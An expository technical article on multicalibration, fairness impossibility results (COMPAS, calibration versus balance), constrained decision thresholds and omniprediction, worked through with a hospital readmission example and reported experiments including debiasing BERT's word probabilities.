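Suppose half of a ward's patients have a minor operation and always stay two days, while the other half have a major one and always stay six. Given the operation, the true variance in each patient's length of stay is 0. A predictor that correctly predicts this variance gives all patients the same prediction, so they form one pool. Stays in that pool average four days and have a variance of 4 rather than the predicted 0, so the predictor is not calibrated.

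Now let the list of groups contain each half and the whole ward, and try to repair the predictions:

1. The audit of the whole ward finds a prediction of 0 and a variance of 4, so the patch raises everyone to 4.
2. The audit of minor operations finds a prediction of 4 and a variance of 0, so the patch returns those patients to 0.
3. The audit of major operations does the same for the other half, and the predictions are back where they started.

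No predictor of the variance alone can be calibrated in all three groups, because the requirements contradict one another. The two halves each require a prediction of 0, but the whole ward then requires 4. Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026) use an example of this kind to show that this is impossible in *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties*.

Predicting the mean as well as the variance removes the contradiction. Patients with minor operations get the (mean, variance) pair (2, 0), and those with major operations get (6, 0). Because the pairs differ, the audit no longer pools the two groups, and the variance within each is 0. More generally, once the mean μ is known, the variance is the average of (y − μ)², so a correction can handle it like any other average.

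Noarov and Roth turn this into an algorithm that corrects the predicted mean among patients with the same predicted variance, then the predicted variance among patients with the same predicted mean, and repeats. The method also works for the expected shortfall, which is the average of the worst losses and is used in banking rules. A correction can target the expected shortfall only together with the quantile where the worst losses begin. Lu and colleagues extend the approach to longer chains of properties, such as the mean, variance and skewness of hospital stays, though each added property requires more labelled data.

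Many other measures of risk cannot be targeted by a correction on their own. Distortion measures reweight outcomes before averaging them, so that bad outcomes can count for more. Noarov and Roth show that means and quantiles are essentially the only members of this large family that a correction can target directly.

### Three experiments with the general form

Zhang and colleagues tried their method on three tasks. In the first, a neural network scored every pixel of a face photograph, and the correction set the score above which a pixel counted as part of the target region. The aim was to miss 7.5% of the region's true pixels, give or take 0.5 percentage points, for women, men, white people and non-white people. The data set had only 118 images, 70% of which were used for calibration.

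In the main run the correction met the target in every group. About 86% of its pixels were correct, against 84% and 92% for the two comparison methods. Those were the uncorrected network and a standard method that fits one threshold for all images. The paper also repeats the experiment with 50 random seeds and gives the average distance from the target:

| Group | Uncorrected | One threshold for all | Corrected by group |
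|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.0020 | 0.0025 | 0.0034 |
| Men | 0.0068 | 0.0092 | 0.0066 |
| White | 0.0077 | 0.0118 | 0.0068 |
| Non-white | 0.0037 | 0.0037 | 0.0029 |

The correction did better than the single threshold for three of the four groups. Its gains over no correction were small relative to the variation between runs, and the result for women was worse. The average distance was still above the tolerance of 0.005 for men and for white people.

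The second task was to sort scientific papers into a tree of subjects. A classifier that can't distinguish a paper about cancer from one about Alzheimer's disease can answer "medical", which is less specific but correct either way. The correction chose how far up the tree to go so that the answer would include the true subject 95% of the time, whichever answer the classifier gave. The groups in this task are sets of answers instead of sets of people.

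The data set contained 46,985 papers. Over 50 runs, the average distance from the overall target was 0.016, compared with 0.093 for the uncorrected classifier and 0.068 for the standard method. For computer science, however, the distance was 0.027, above the tolerance of 0.025 and worse than the uncorrected classifier's 0.014.

Zhang and colleagues say they aim for 95% coverage, plus or minus 2.5 percentage points, for each answer. Their constraint is weaker because it multiplies each answer's gap from 95% by how often that answer occurs. An answer given for one paper in ten could miss the target by 25 points and still satisfy the constraint.

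### Changing a language model's word choices

The third experiment is the one that needs many outputs. BERT, a language model that fills in missing words, gives a probability to every word in its vocabulary. The aim was that words from certain lists, such as professions stereotyped as male, should be equally likely in sentences about men and sentences about women. For each kind of sentence A and each word list U, the constraint is

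Pr(x in A) · |Pr(word in U | x in A) − Pr(word in U)| ≤ 0.002.

Suppose half the sentences are about men, and the listed professions have a probability of 3% in those sentences and 1% in the others. The constraint's value is then 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005. The gap between the two kinds of sentences has to shrink from 2 percentage points to 0.8 to meet the constraint.

The error function is s = p(x) − E[p(x)], the difference between the word probabilities for one sentence and their average over all sentences. If a list of words is too likely in sentences about men, the patch subtracts a small amount from the probability of each listed word in those sentences, then replaces the result with the nearest valid set of probabilities.

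Zhang and colleagues used sentences from five collections of real text and, separately, 503 sentences built from templates. In the main run on real text, every list met the tolerance. A general measure of prediction error, cross-entropy on randomly hidden words, barely changed, from 9.9291 to 9.9285. The averages over ten runs are less impressive:

| Word list | Sentences about women, before → after | Sentences about men, before → after |
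|---|---|---|
| Adjectives stereotyped as female | 0.0017 → 0.0012 | 0.0019 → 0.0018 |
| Adjectives stereotyped as male | 0.0003 → 0.0003 | 0.0004 → 0.0005 |
| Professions stereotyped as female | 0.0004 → 0.0004 | 0.0004 → 0.0004 |
| Professions stereotyped as male | 0.0031 → 0.0025 | 0.0025 → 0.0018 |
| Pleasant words | 0.0034 → 0.0027 | 0.0026 → 0.0031 |
| Unpleasant words | 0.0004 → 0.0004 | 0.0005 → 0.0004 |

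The bias in male professions fell by a fifth in sentences about women and by more than a quarter in sentences about men. Half the lists had little bias to begin with. Pleasant words became more biased in sentences about men, and three of the twelve averages remained above the tolerance. The paper calls the improvement significant, but only the change in female adjectives in sentences about women was large compared with the variation between runs.

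This constraint also differs from calibration because its error function does not contain the outcome y. The potential is half the average squared distance between each sentence's probabilities and the overall average, so it is lowest when the model gives every sentence the same probabilities. Unlike in multicalibration, a patch can therefore move the model away from the words people actually use and make its predictions worse overall. The owner has to measure accuracy separately, as Zhang and colleagues did.

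### Demands that do not fit

A constraint of this kind is an average, over a fixed population, of something computed from the inputs, outputs and outcomes, so it cannot require a predictor to base its scores on particular reasons. Suppose everyone at the north clinic lives in one postal district and no other patient does. One predictor uses the clinic and another uses the postal district, and they give every patient the same score. They satisfy the same constraints, although the correct explanation of a patient's score depends on which predictor produced it. The hospital could make the model write an explanation and ask reviewers to label it as accurate or not, but the constraint would then apply to the reviewers' labels, including their mistakes.

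Requirements on long sequences can in principle be written as constraints, but the number of possible sequences quickly becomes too large. A correction could treat a whole sentence as a single output, but with a vocabulary of 30,000 words there are about 10⁸⁹ possible twenty-word sentences. Correcting one step at a time is easier but can miss combinations. For example, an office program may open a confidential file in half of its runs and email an outsider in half of its runs. The average at each step is the same whether the two always happen together or never do. Measuring how often the program sends the email only in runs where it opened the file would show the difference. But the number of possible histories multiplies with every step, as the number of cells does with every overlapping group, so most histories would have no labelled examples.

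*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) proves that training a model to predict the next word well also makes its text harder for any program with limited computing power to distinguish from the training text. This is useful for producing text that resembles the training data, but not for removing a pattern found in that data. *Defensive Generation* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives an efficient method for predicting whole distributions of outcomes with many categories or parts. The predictions pass infinitely many tests, including tests of variance and higher moments, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T cases. The method learns from observed outcomes, so it does not show what would have happened after an action that nobody took.

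Acting on the predictions causes a further problem because it changes the population. If a high score leads to a follow-up visit that prevents the event, raising the score lowers the event rate. The proof that the repairs end assumes that the population stays the same while f changes. If the population changes too, a repair may fail to reduce the error it was meant to correct.

Finally, the proof needs a single potential that works for all the constraints. Suppose the hospital wants calibrated scores and also wants patients over 65 to have the same average score as younger patients. The true event rate is 0.65 for the older patients and 0.3 for the younger ones. Repairs for calibration move the two averages towards these rates, and repairs for equality move them back together. Each requirement fits the form and has its own potential, but no predictor satisfies both.

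## Which sets of constraints no predictor can satisfy

The hospital could have foreseen the conflict between calibration and equal average scores by checking whether the true conditional probability p* satisfies both requirements. If p* satisfies every requirement, then at least one predictor can meet them all, however many there are and however much their groups overlap. p* satisfies multiaccuracy and multicalibration for any list of groups. In *Multi-group Agnostic PAC Learnability*, Rothblum and Yona (2021) use the same property to distinguish such guarantees from requirements of parity between groups, which can conflict with accuracy.

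A requirement that p* violates may still be easy to meet by itself, but it can conflict with other requirements. For example, p* violates the requirement that the two age groups have equal average scores, because their true event rates are 0.65 and 0.3. The base predictor meets it by giving everyone 0.475. Adding calibration within each group makes equal averages impossible, because it fixes the averages at the true rates, which are 0.35 apart. If the hospital lets each average be off by up to 0.1, the gap can shrink to 0.15 but no further.

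For other properties of the outcome, the check uses the property's true value instead of p*. The variance of hospital stays fails the check if it is predicted without the mean.

### Equal precision and equal error rates

The patients' association wants healthy patients over 65 to get false alarms no more often than healthy younger patients. Suppose the scores are the true probabilities and a score above 0.5 triggers an alarm. Then only patients over 65 at the north clinic trigger alarms, so one in seven healthy patients over 65 gets a false alarm and no younger patient does.

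The best-known dispute over such constraints concerns COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black defendants high risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Northpointe, the developer, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that equally reliable ratings lead to different error rates when the groups reoffend at different rates.

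The argument uses four quantities for each group. The base rate p is the share of people who have the event. The precision, or PPV, is the share of alarms that are correct. The miss rate, or FNR, is the share of events without an alarm, and the false positive rate, or FPR, is the share of event-free people who get one. In a group of N people:

1. pN people have the event, and (1 − FNR) · pN of them get an alarm.
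2. For every correct alarm there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones.
3. Dividing the number of false alarms by the (1 − p)N people without the event gives the false positive rate.

FPR = p/(1 − p) · (1 − PPV)/PPV · (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same precision and miss rate, only the base rate on the right-hand side can differ between them. The table applies the formula to groups with base rates of 0.5 and 0.2.

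| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Events | 500 | 200 |
| Correct alarms, at a miss rate of 0.2 | 400 | 160 |
| False alarms, at a precision of 0.8 | 100 | 40 |
| People without the event | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 0.20 | 0.05 |

The owner can lower group A's false positive rate to 0.05 only by giving up one of the other equalities. Group A's miss rate could rise from 0.2 to 0.8, or its precision could rise from 0.8 to 0.94. Raising the precision would require a better predictor for that group.

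In Chouldechova's data on 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If precision and miss rates were equal across the two groups, the formula would make the false positive rate 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The rest of the gap that ProPublica found comes mainly from Black defendants' lower miss rate. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) simulated 20,000 people in two groups with base rates of 50% and 30%, and found that no threshold closed the gap in error rates.

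Even p* can violate a constraint of equal precision. If the hospital lowers its threshold to 0.3, alarms based on the true probabilities are correct for 65% of the over-65s who trigger them but only 40% of the younger patients who do. The scores are perfectly calibrated, but precision differs because more of the older patients have probabilities far above the threshold.

### The same conflict for scores

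Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a version that needs no threshold. They ask for calibration within both groups and for two kinds of balance: people who have the event should get the same average score in both groups, and so should people who don't. Call these two averages u and w. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so

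p · u + (1 − p) · w = p, which rearranges to w/(1 − u) = p/(1 − p).

The left-hand side is the same for both groups, so their base rates must be equal too. The only exception is when u = 1 and w = 0, where the left-hand side is undefined and every prediction is perfect.

The theorem has two exceptions, equal base rates and perfect prediction. When base rates are equal, a single score for everyone can meet all three conditions, but it doesn't distinguish high-risk patients from low-risk ones. Perfect prediction requires every case to have a true probability of 0 or 1. The hospital cannot achieve that by correcting its scores, since even in the riskiest cell 10% of patients avoid the event. Kleinberg and colleagues show that a predictor can come close to meeting all three conditions only when base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect.

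The proof uses only the groups' average scores, so multiaccuracy for the two groups is already enough to cause the conflict.

An owner might keep calibration and require only one kind of balance. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) show in *On Fairness and Calibration* that this is sometimes possible, but it is impossible for the hospital. If a predictor is calibrated for patients over 65, its average score among the healthy patients in that group must lie between 0.47, which p* gives, and 0.65, which a constant score gives. The corresponding range for healthy younger patients is 0.29 to 0.30. These ranges don't overlap, and neither do the ranges for patients who have the event.

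Suppose better records brought the best achievable average scores for healthy patients down to 0.25 for the over-65s and 0.2 for the younger ones. The hospital could then pick half the younger patients at random and replace their scores with their group's average, 0.3. The average for healthy younger patients would rise to 0.25, and the scores would stay calibrated. Pleiss and colleagues prove that no calibrated method does better than this if the original scores were the best available. They also call the method unsatisfactory, because it equalizes the averages by withholding useful information from randomly chosen patients.

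These results rest on two assumptions that can be changed. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) describes work by Reich and Vijaykumar that avoids the conflict by requiring the scores to be calibrated but only the decisions to have equal error rates. The paper also reports that equal error rates and equal precision can be compatible when people change their behaviour in response to the rule, because base rates are then no longer fixed.

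### How a correction moves the errors

Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, work out how much violation must remain. They measure miscalibration as the difference in event rates between two groups among people with the same score, and imbalance as the difference in average scores among people with the same outcome. Each difference gets more weight where there are more people and where the groups are more evenly mixed. If the score is calibrated for the population as a whole and the outcome is 0 or 1, then for the hospital's age groups

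miscalibration + imbalance = E[(y − f)²] · (Pr[over 65 | event] − Pr[over 65 | no event]).

Patients over 65 make up 68% of those who have the event and 33% of those who don't, so the last factor is 0.351 for every predictor.

| Predictor | Squared error | Miscalibration | Imbalance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base predictor, 0.475 for everyone | 0.2494 | 0.0875 | 0 | 0.0875 |
| True probabilities p* | 0.1825 | 0 | 0.0640 | 0.0640 |

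Multicalibration thus lowers the total by about a quarter, and all of the remainder is imbalance. The geriatrician gets reliable scores, while the patients' association sees a difference between healthy older and younger patients that did not exist before. Which predictor is fairer depends on which of the two differences matters more, and the identity does not determine that. Its terms can also cancel when a difference that favours one group offsets one that favours the other, so a small total may hide large violations.

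Elzayn and Goldin tried several standard fairness methods on the COMPAS data. Those that reduced one kind of violation tended to increase another, and they also raised the total violation because they made the predictions less accurate.

The conflict can sometimes be avoided when the outcome has more than two values. Elzayn and Goldin give a counterexample, rescaled here to hospital stays. Half the patients have minor operations and stay between 0 and 10 days, and the other half have major operations and stay between 10 and 20. Within each range, stays are evenly spread and don't depend on age. The predictor predicts 5 days for a minor operation and 15 for a major one. Patients over 65 make up 10% of those having minor operations and 90% of those having major ones, so their average stay is 14 days, compared with 6 for younger patients. The predictions are still calibrated in both age groups,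 and patients with the same length of stay get the same prediction whatever their age.

This works because the operation explains the whole difference between the age groups, and because the length of a stay is enough to tell which operation the patient had. The paper also proves that the conflict returns if two conditions hold: a group's share of cases only rises or only falls as the outcome increases, and the average prediction never changes faster than the outcome. In the example, the average prediction jumps by 10 days at a stay of 10 days, which breaks the second condition.

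### Demands for equality that conflict with each other

Giving up calibration does not make every form of equality compatible. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, compare three requirements:

- Independence: scores have the same distribution in both groups.
- Separation: scores have the same distribution in both groups among people with the same outcome.
- Sufficiency: people with the same score have the same event rate in both groups. Calibration within groups is a special case.

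When base rates differ between groups, no score satisfies both independence and sufficiency. The hospital faced this conflict between equal averages and calibration. Only a perfect score satisfies both separation and sufficiency, and any score that satisfies both independence and separation carries no information about the outcome. To see why this last result holds, suppose people who have the event tend to score higher than people who don't, by the same amount in both groups. The group with more events then has more high scores, so independence fails.

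For alarms, Matsui Smola and Smola turn this into a bound. Let ε be the gap between the groups in the share of people who trigger alarms, and let ρ be the larger of the gaps in the false positive rate and in the miss rate. In each group, the share of events that trigger an alarm can exceed the false positive rate by at most

(ε + ρ)/|p₁ − p₂|,

where p₁ and p₂ are the base rates. The hospital's age groups have base rates 0.35 apart. If it allows ε = 0.05 and ρ = 0.02, patients who will have the event can be at most 20 percentage points more likely to trigger an alarm than patients who won't.

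Equal alarm rates force errors when base rates differ, even with no other requirement. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (2019) proves that at least one group then has an error rate of at least half the difference in base rates. With base rates of 0.65 among the over-65s and 0.3 among the younger patients, giving alarms to a share r of each group leads to error rates of at least |0.65 − r| and |0.3 − r|, respectively. These bounds add up to at least 0.35, so at least one group's error rate is 0.175 or more.

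### Matching the best rule for every group

Some groups would rather have accurate predictions than equal ones. Each might propose the rule that works best for its own members and ask that the shared predictor do nearly as well for them. If the groups don't overlap, the predictor can apply each group's rule to its own members. *Advancing subgroup fairness via sleeping experts* (Blum and Lykouris, 2019) shows that when groups overlap, meeting every group's request can be impossible, even though no group asks for equality with another.

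In one counterexample, groups A and B have 100 members each and share 20 of them. The event happens to all 80 people who are only in A and to none of the 80 who are only in B. It happens to half of the shared people, and nothing in the records shows which half. The goal for each group is a low average of its false positive rate and its miss rate.

The best rule for group A gives an alarm to the 80 people who are only in A and not to the 20 who are in both groups. It misses 10 of the group's 90 events and raises no false alarms, so its miss rate and false-alarm rate average 1/18. The best rule for group B gives an alarm only to the 20 shared people. It misses no events but raises false alarms for 10 of the group's 90 event-free people, so its two rates also average 1/18.

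A single predictor has to treat the shared people in one way. If it gives each of them an alarm with probability q, the averages are at least

½ · (q + (1 − q)/9) for group A and ½ · ((1 − q) + q/9) for group B.

The two groups' averages always add up to 10/18, so at least one group has an average of 5/18 or more, which is at least five times its average under its own rule.

The best rules for the two groups differ because the same mistake counts differently in each. A false alarm for someone in both groups adds 1/10 to A's false positive rate but only 1/90 to B's. In general, the best rule for a group under this measure raises an alarm for anyone whose risk exceeds the group's base rate. The same conflict arises at the hospital for north clinic patients under 65, whose risk is 0.4. The best rule for younger patients, whose base rate is 0.3, raises an alarm for them, but the best rule for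 the north clinic, whose base rate is 0.65, doesn't.

With the plain error rate, a mistake about a person who belongs to both groups adds 1/100 to each group's error, so the conflict disappears. Blum and Lykouris prove that one predictor can then do nearly as well on each group as that group's own rule.

Rothblum and Yona ask which losses allow this for every population, every list of groups and every set of competing rules. The error rate is an average of separate losses for each person, but a loss doesn't need that form to qualify. Calibration error depends on everyone who shares a score, and p* still brings it to zero in every group.

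Their answer assumes that the loss is unambiguous: for a single person with a known probability of the event, exactly one prediction has the lowest loss. Squared error meets this condition. A loss that only penalises different treatment of similar people does not, because any prediction is perfect for a person considered alone. Under this assumption, one predictor can always compete with the best rule for every group exactly when there is a fixed function F such that the predictions

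F(x, p*(x))

minimise the loss in every population. The best prediction for a person may therefore depend on that person's features and risk, but not on who else is in the population. For squared error, F returns the risk itself. For the plain error rate, it returns 1 if the risk is at least 0.5 and 0 otherwise.

One direction of the proof assumes that such an F exists. The same predictions are then the best possible in every group, so no group's own rule can beat them. The other direction uses a list of groups that contains each kind of person as a separate group, plus the whole population. Each group with one kind of person has only one acceptable prediction, so together these groups fix the entire predictor. If those predictions are not also the best for the whole population, no predictor satisfies every group on the list.

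The average of the false positive and miss rates has no such F, because the right decision for a person with a risk of 0.5 depends on the base rate in their group. Rothblum and Yona give another example, a loss that combines errors with a large penalty for treating similar people differently. Suppose a few patients who will have the event resemble a much larger set who won't. In a group made up of both, the loss is lowest when nobody gets an alarm. But in a group that contains the few and other patients who will have the event, the loss is lowest when everyone gets one.

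A loss that fails the test can still be harmless for a particular hospital, for instance if its groups do not overlap. If a loss passes, the guarantee is only to match the best of the competing rules, which is little help if all of them are bad for some group.

### Parity across a very long list of groups

Checking a predictor on a short list of groups can hide large differences within those groups. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) describes a classifier that says yes to Black men and white women and no to everyone else. If race and gender are independent and evenly split, it says yes to half of each gender and half of each race, but to every Black man and no Black woman. The natural remedy is to add such combinations to the list, as multicalibration does.

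As the list of groups grows, multicalibration forces the scores closer to p*, but parity, which requires equal alarm rates, forces the predictor to use less of the information in the records. Suppose the hospital lists every set of patients that its records can describe. One of those sets contains exactly the patients who trigger alarms, so its alarm rate is 100%, while the rate among the remaining patients is 0. The hospital can equalize the rates only by giving an alarm to everyone, to nobody, or at random with the same probability for each patient. Requiring equal false positive rates has the same result if every kind of patient is sometimes healthy. Kearns and colleagues point out that any imperfect classifier is unfair to the group of people it misclassifies.

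*A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Debiasing Trained Machine Learning Models* (2021) puts a number on this for a sensitive attribute such as sex. Take any fixed yes-or-no rule and look for the division of the population into two parts that makes it look worst. The covariance between the decision and the attribute, averaged over the two parts without regard to sign, is then at least

½ · E|γ(x) − γ̄| · min(r, 1 − r),

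where γ(x) is the probability that someone with features x has the attribute, γ̄ is its average and r is the share of people who get a yes. If half the population has the attribute, the features reveal it completely and 30% of people get a yes, the bound is 0.075. That corresponds to an average gap of at least 30 percentage points between people with and without the attribute in the same part. The bound is zero only if the rule treats everyone alike or the features contain no information about the attribute.

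Moderately rich lists of constraints are easier to satisfy. Kearns and colleagues used crime data to train classifiers whose false positive rates were approximately equal across every group defined by a cutoff on a weighted sum of 18 protected attributes. The classifiers were still accurate enough for their predictions to be informative.

However, Matsui Smola and Smola prove that if two groups' records differ in any way, a predictor can pass every parity test on a finite list and another test will still detect a difference. This is a reason not to treat passing the list as proof of fairness. It is weaker as evidence of injustice, because the extra test is a mathematical construction and may measure something nobody would object to.

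### When people disagree about the outcome

So far everyone has used the same definition of an event. Suppose instead that the hospital's managers count any return within a month, which happens to 65% of patients over 65, while the geriatrician counts only emergency returns, which happen to 45%. A single score can be calibrated for either definition, but not for both.

Let y₁ and y₂ be the two outcomes and let d be the size of the difference between their averages in a group G. The score's bias is E[f − y₁ | G] for the managers and E[f − y₂ | G] for the geriatrician. Subtracting one from the other removes f, so the biases differ by exactly d whatever the score is. Their absolute values therefore add up to at least d, and the larger is at least

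d/2.

Here d is 0.2. An average score of 0.55 is off by 0.1 for both parties, and a score of 0.65 is right for the managers but off by 0.2 for the geriatrician. Training on a mixture of the two kinds of label only produces a compromise. With 70% of the labels from the managers, the average score is 0.59, which is 0.06 too low for them and 0.14 too high for the geriatrician. More data would give a more precise estimate of d but would not make it smaller. A repair loop that audits for both outcomes would keep raising the scores to fit one and lowering them to fit the other, unless the tolerances were wide enough to cover the difference.

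The hospital should measure the disagreement separately in each group. If the managers' definition gave a rate 0.2 higher than the geriatrician's among older patients and 0.2 lower among an equal number of younger patients, the two definitions would give the same overall rate, and a single score could match both overall. But within each age group, the score's average would differ from one definition's rate by at least 0.1.

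Predicting both outcomes removes the conflict. The true probabilities of y₁ and y₂ satisfy every calibration requirement for their own outcome, so the pair passes the check at the start of this section. A nurse who sees both scores also needs each to be calibrated among patients who share the same pair of scores, and the true pair satisfies that too. The hospital must observe and label both outcomes, which is harder when one party cares about something that leaves no record. For example, Kleinberg and colleagues describe courts' risk tools as predicting future arrest. Someone who cares about crimes that never lead to an arrest has a different target, and court records contain no labels for it.

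Whoever decides on follow-up visits then has to resolve the disagreement. Suppose a patient needs a score above 0.5 to get a visit, and a patient over 65 scores 0.65 for any return and 0.45 for an emergency return. If the hospital averages the two scores with weight w on the first, this patient gets a visit whenever w is above 0.25. The weight makes no difference when both scores are on the same side of 0.5, so the parties only need to settle the cases where one score is above it and the other below.

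## Applying conflicting requirements to decisions instead of predictions

The patients' association asked for equal treatment in alarms, and the hospital can grant that without changing the scores. It first makes the predictor multicalibrated, then turns the scores into decisions under whatever constraints apply at the time. Calibrated scores must differ on average between groups with different event rates, but the decisions don't have to follow a single threshold.

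Globus-Harris, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Multicalibrated Regression for Downstream Fairness*, worked out this two-stage design for yes-or-no decisions. They look for the alarm rule h that solves the following problem:

minimize Pr[h(x) ≠ y]
subject to w_g · |FPR_g(h) − FPR(h)| ≤ γ for every listed group g.

Here FPR_g is the false positive rate in group g, FPR is the rate in the whole population, and w_g is the share of the population that is both in g and healthy. This weight makes the constraint looser for small groups, as in some definitions of multicalibration.

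### Why one number per group is enough

With k overlapping groups, the hospital might need a different threshold for each of up to 2ᵏ cells, but Globus-Harris and colleagues prove that k numbers determine them all.

The proof attaches a price λ_g to each group's constraint. The price is positive if the group's healthy members would otherwise get too many false alarms, negative if they would get too few, and zero if the constraint makes no difference. Missing an event costs 1, and a false alarm costs 1 + s(x), where

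s(x) = Σ_g λ_g · (1{x in g} − β_g)

and β_g is the share of all healthy people who belong to g. Subtracting β_g accounts for the fact that a false alarm also raises the population's rate, with which the group's rate is compared. For a patient with score f(x), the expected cost is (1 − f(x)) · (1 + s(x)) with an alarm and f(x) without one. The alarm is cheaper when

f(x) > (1 + s(x)) / (2 + s(x)).

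Without constraints, s is 0 and the threshold is 0.5. If s falls below −1, everyone with that combination of groups gets an alarm.

The table shows the formula applied to the hospital's true probabilities when false positive rates must be exactly equal. Each entry gives the threshold and who gets an alarm.

| Patients (a quarter each) | Score | No constraint | Equal by age | Equal by age and by clinic |
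|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither over 65 nor at the north clinic | 0.2 | 0.5, nobody | 0.4, nobody | 0.2, a quarter |
| Over 65 only | 0.4 | 0.5, nobody | 0.625, nobody | 0.579, nobody |
| North clinic only | 0.4 | 0.5, nobody | 0.4, a third | 0.579, nobody |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.5, everyone | 0.625, everyone | 0.714, everyone |
| Wrong decisions | | 27.5% | 29.2% | 31.3% |

Equal false alarm rates by age require a penalty of 1. The younger north clinic patients then score exactly at their threshold, and the hospital picks a third of them at random. In each age group, one in seven healthy patients gets a false alarm.

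With the clinic constraint added, the rule gives alarms to a quarter of the patients at the lowest risk but to none of those with a risk of 0.4. An alarm for someone in neither of the two groups raises only the hospital's rate, whereas an alarm for someone in just one of them would also raise that group's rate. The rule is the most accurate one that meets both constraints, but the people who asked for those constraints may not want it.

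The same calculation covers other kinds of parity, with β_g measured among the people each rate covers. The threshold is 1/(2 + s) for equal miss rates and (1 + s)/2 for equal alarm rates. For equal overall error rates, it stays at 0.5 because the penalty applies to both kinds of mistake. Equalizing these rates therefore requires deliberately making some bad decisions. Without constraints, the hospital is wrong about 25% of older patients and 30% of younger ones, so it would have to add mistakes about older patients until their error rate is also 30%.

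### Counting false alarms without labels

To set the prices, the hospital has to know how many false alarms a rule would cause in each group. If the scores are right, a patient with score f(x) is healthy with probability 1 − f(x), so the share of the population that is in g and gets a false alarm is

E[h(x) · 1{x in g} · (1 − f(x))].

The algorithm doesn't use the outcome y, so the hospital can run it on current patients whose outcomes it doesn't know yet. All penalties start at zero. In each round, the algorithm applies the threshold rule, computes the false positive rates from the scores, and raises or lowers the penalties for groups whose rates are too high or too low. For each decision, the final rule picks a round at random and applies that round's threshold rule. No round trains a model, whereas a standard method of training with constraints fits a new one each round.

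This shortcut depends on calibration within groups. Suppose the hospital had stopped at the multiaccurate scores of 0.125, 0.475, 0.475 and 0.825. Based on these scores, giving an alarm to everyone in the last cell would produce false alarms for 25% of healthy older patients, but the real figure is 14%. To match the 25% among healthy younger patients, the algorithm would give alarms to two thirds of the younger north clinic patients. The real false alarm rate among healthy younger patients would then be 29%, about twice the rate among healthy older patients.

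### How accurate the scores have to be

Scores equal to p* would give the best possible rule, but Globus-Harris and colleagues need much less. They compare their rule with h*, the best rule that meets the constraint within some class, such as all small decision trees. The argument has three steps:

1. Judged by the scores, h* makes about as many mistakes of each kind as it really does. This requires calibration on the cases where h* raises an alarm, both overall and within each group.
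2. Judged by the scores, the threshold rule is at least as accurate as h*, because it is the best of all rules that meet the constraint.
3. The threshold rule's real error is close to its error judged by the scores. This requires calibration on the sets of cases where such threshold rules raise an alarm.

The predictor must therefore pass more tests than a list of groups alone would supply. When groups overlap, the tests in the third step are an extra demand, because who gets an alarm depends on the score and on several memberships at once. If the multicalibration error is at most α for all these tests, the final rule's error exceeds that of h* by at most

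5α + 4√α.

For α = 0.01 this is 0.45, which is too large to be useful. For α = 0.0001 it is about 0.04. The algorithm also lets the false positive rates computed from the scores exceed the tolerance by up to √α + 2α, which is about 0.01 for α = 0.0001.

Results in practice may be much better than these bounds. In the paper's experiment on Pennsylvania census data, with overlapping groups defined by gender and race, the largest violation after 2,000 rounds was 0.0098, within the tolerance of 0.01, and the error was 19.9%. The base predictor was a set of boosted trees without multicalibration, so the experiment supports the second stage but doesn't show how much the first one contributes.

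### Changing the constraints later

When the constraints change, the hospital keeps its scores and recomputes only the constraint multipliers. It can switch between any columns of the table, tighten or loosen a tolerance, or replace equal false positive rates with equal miss rates. If the association withdraws its demand, the multipliers return to zero and the share of wrong decisions to 27.5%.

If a hospital had trained a yes-or-no classifier to meet both constraints, the classifier would treat most patients with a risk of 0.2 exactly like those with a risk of 0.4. The hospital would have to retrain it to apply a new rule that separates them. Even with the two-stage design, the scores may be miscalibrated for a group that was not on the original list. If someone asks for parity for that group, the hospital first needs labelled cases to audit and patch the scores.

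### One predictor for many losses

The harm from each kind of mistake can change, as can the constraints. A threshold of 0.5 is best when an unnecessary visit is as bad as a missed event. If a missed event is three times as bad, the best threshold is 0.25, so patients with a risk of 0.4 should get visits.

A predictor that can serve many such purposes is called an omnipredictor. Let 𝓛 be a family of losses and 𝒞 a class of competing rules. For a loss ℓ, let k_ℓ(v) be the best action if the event has probability v. Then f is an omnipredictor with error ε if

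E[ℓ(y, k_ℓ(f(x)))] ≤ E[ℓ(y, c(x))] + ε for every ℓ in 𝓛 and every c in 𝒞.

As *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* (2025) points out, the owner can choose the loss after training and doesn't need to retrain.

Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues introduced the idea in *Omnipredictors* (2021) and proved that multicalibration is enough for all losses that are convex and don't change too abruptly. When a loss is convex, the loss from an average of several actions is never more than the average of their losses. A competing rule c may give different actions to patients who share a score v. Replacing these actions with two averages, one for the patients who will have the event and one for those who won't, cannot raise the expected loss. Multicalibration makes the two averages nearly equal, because c's actions are almost unrelated to the outcome once the score is known. So giving all these patients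 the same action can do nearly as well as c, and the best such action is k_ℓ(v).

*From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* (2023) describes a later theorem that drops the convexity assumption and requires only overall calibration plus multiaccuracy with respect to the competing rules. If the scores were the true probabilities, k_ℓ would be the best possible rule. Calibration ensures that k_ℓ has the same loss in the real world as in this hypothetical one, and multiaccuracy ensures the same for each competing rule.

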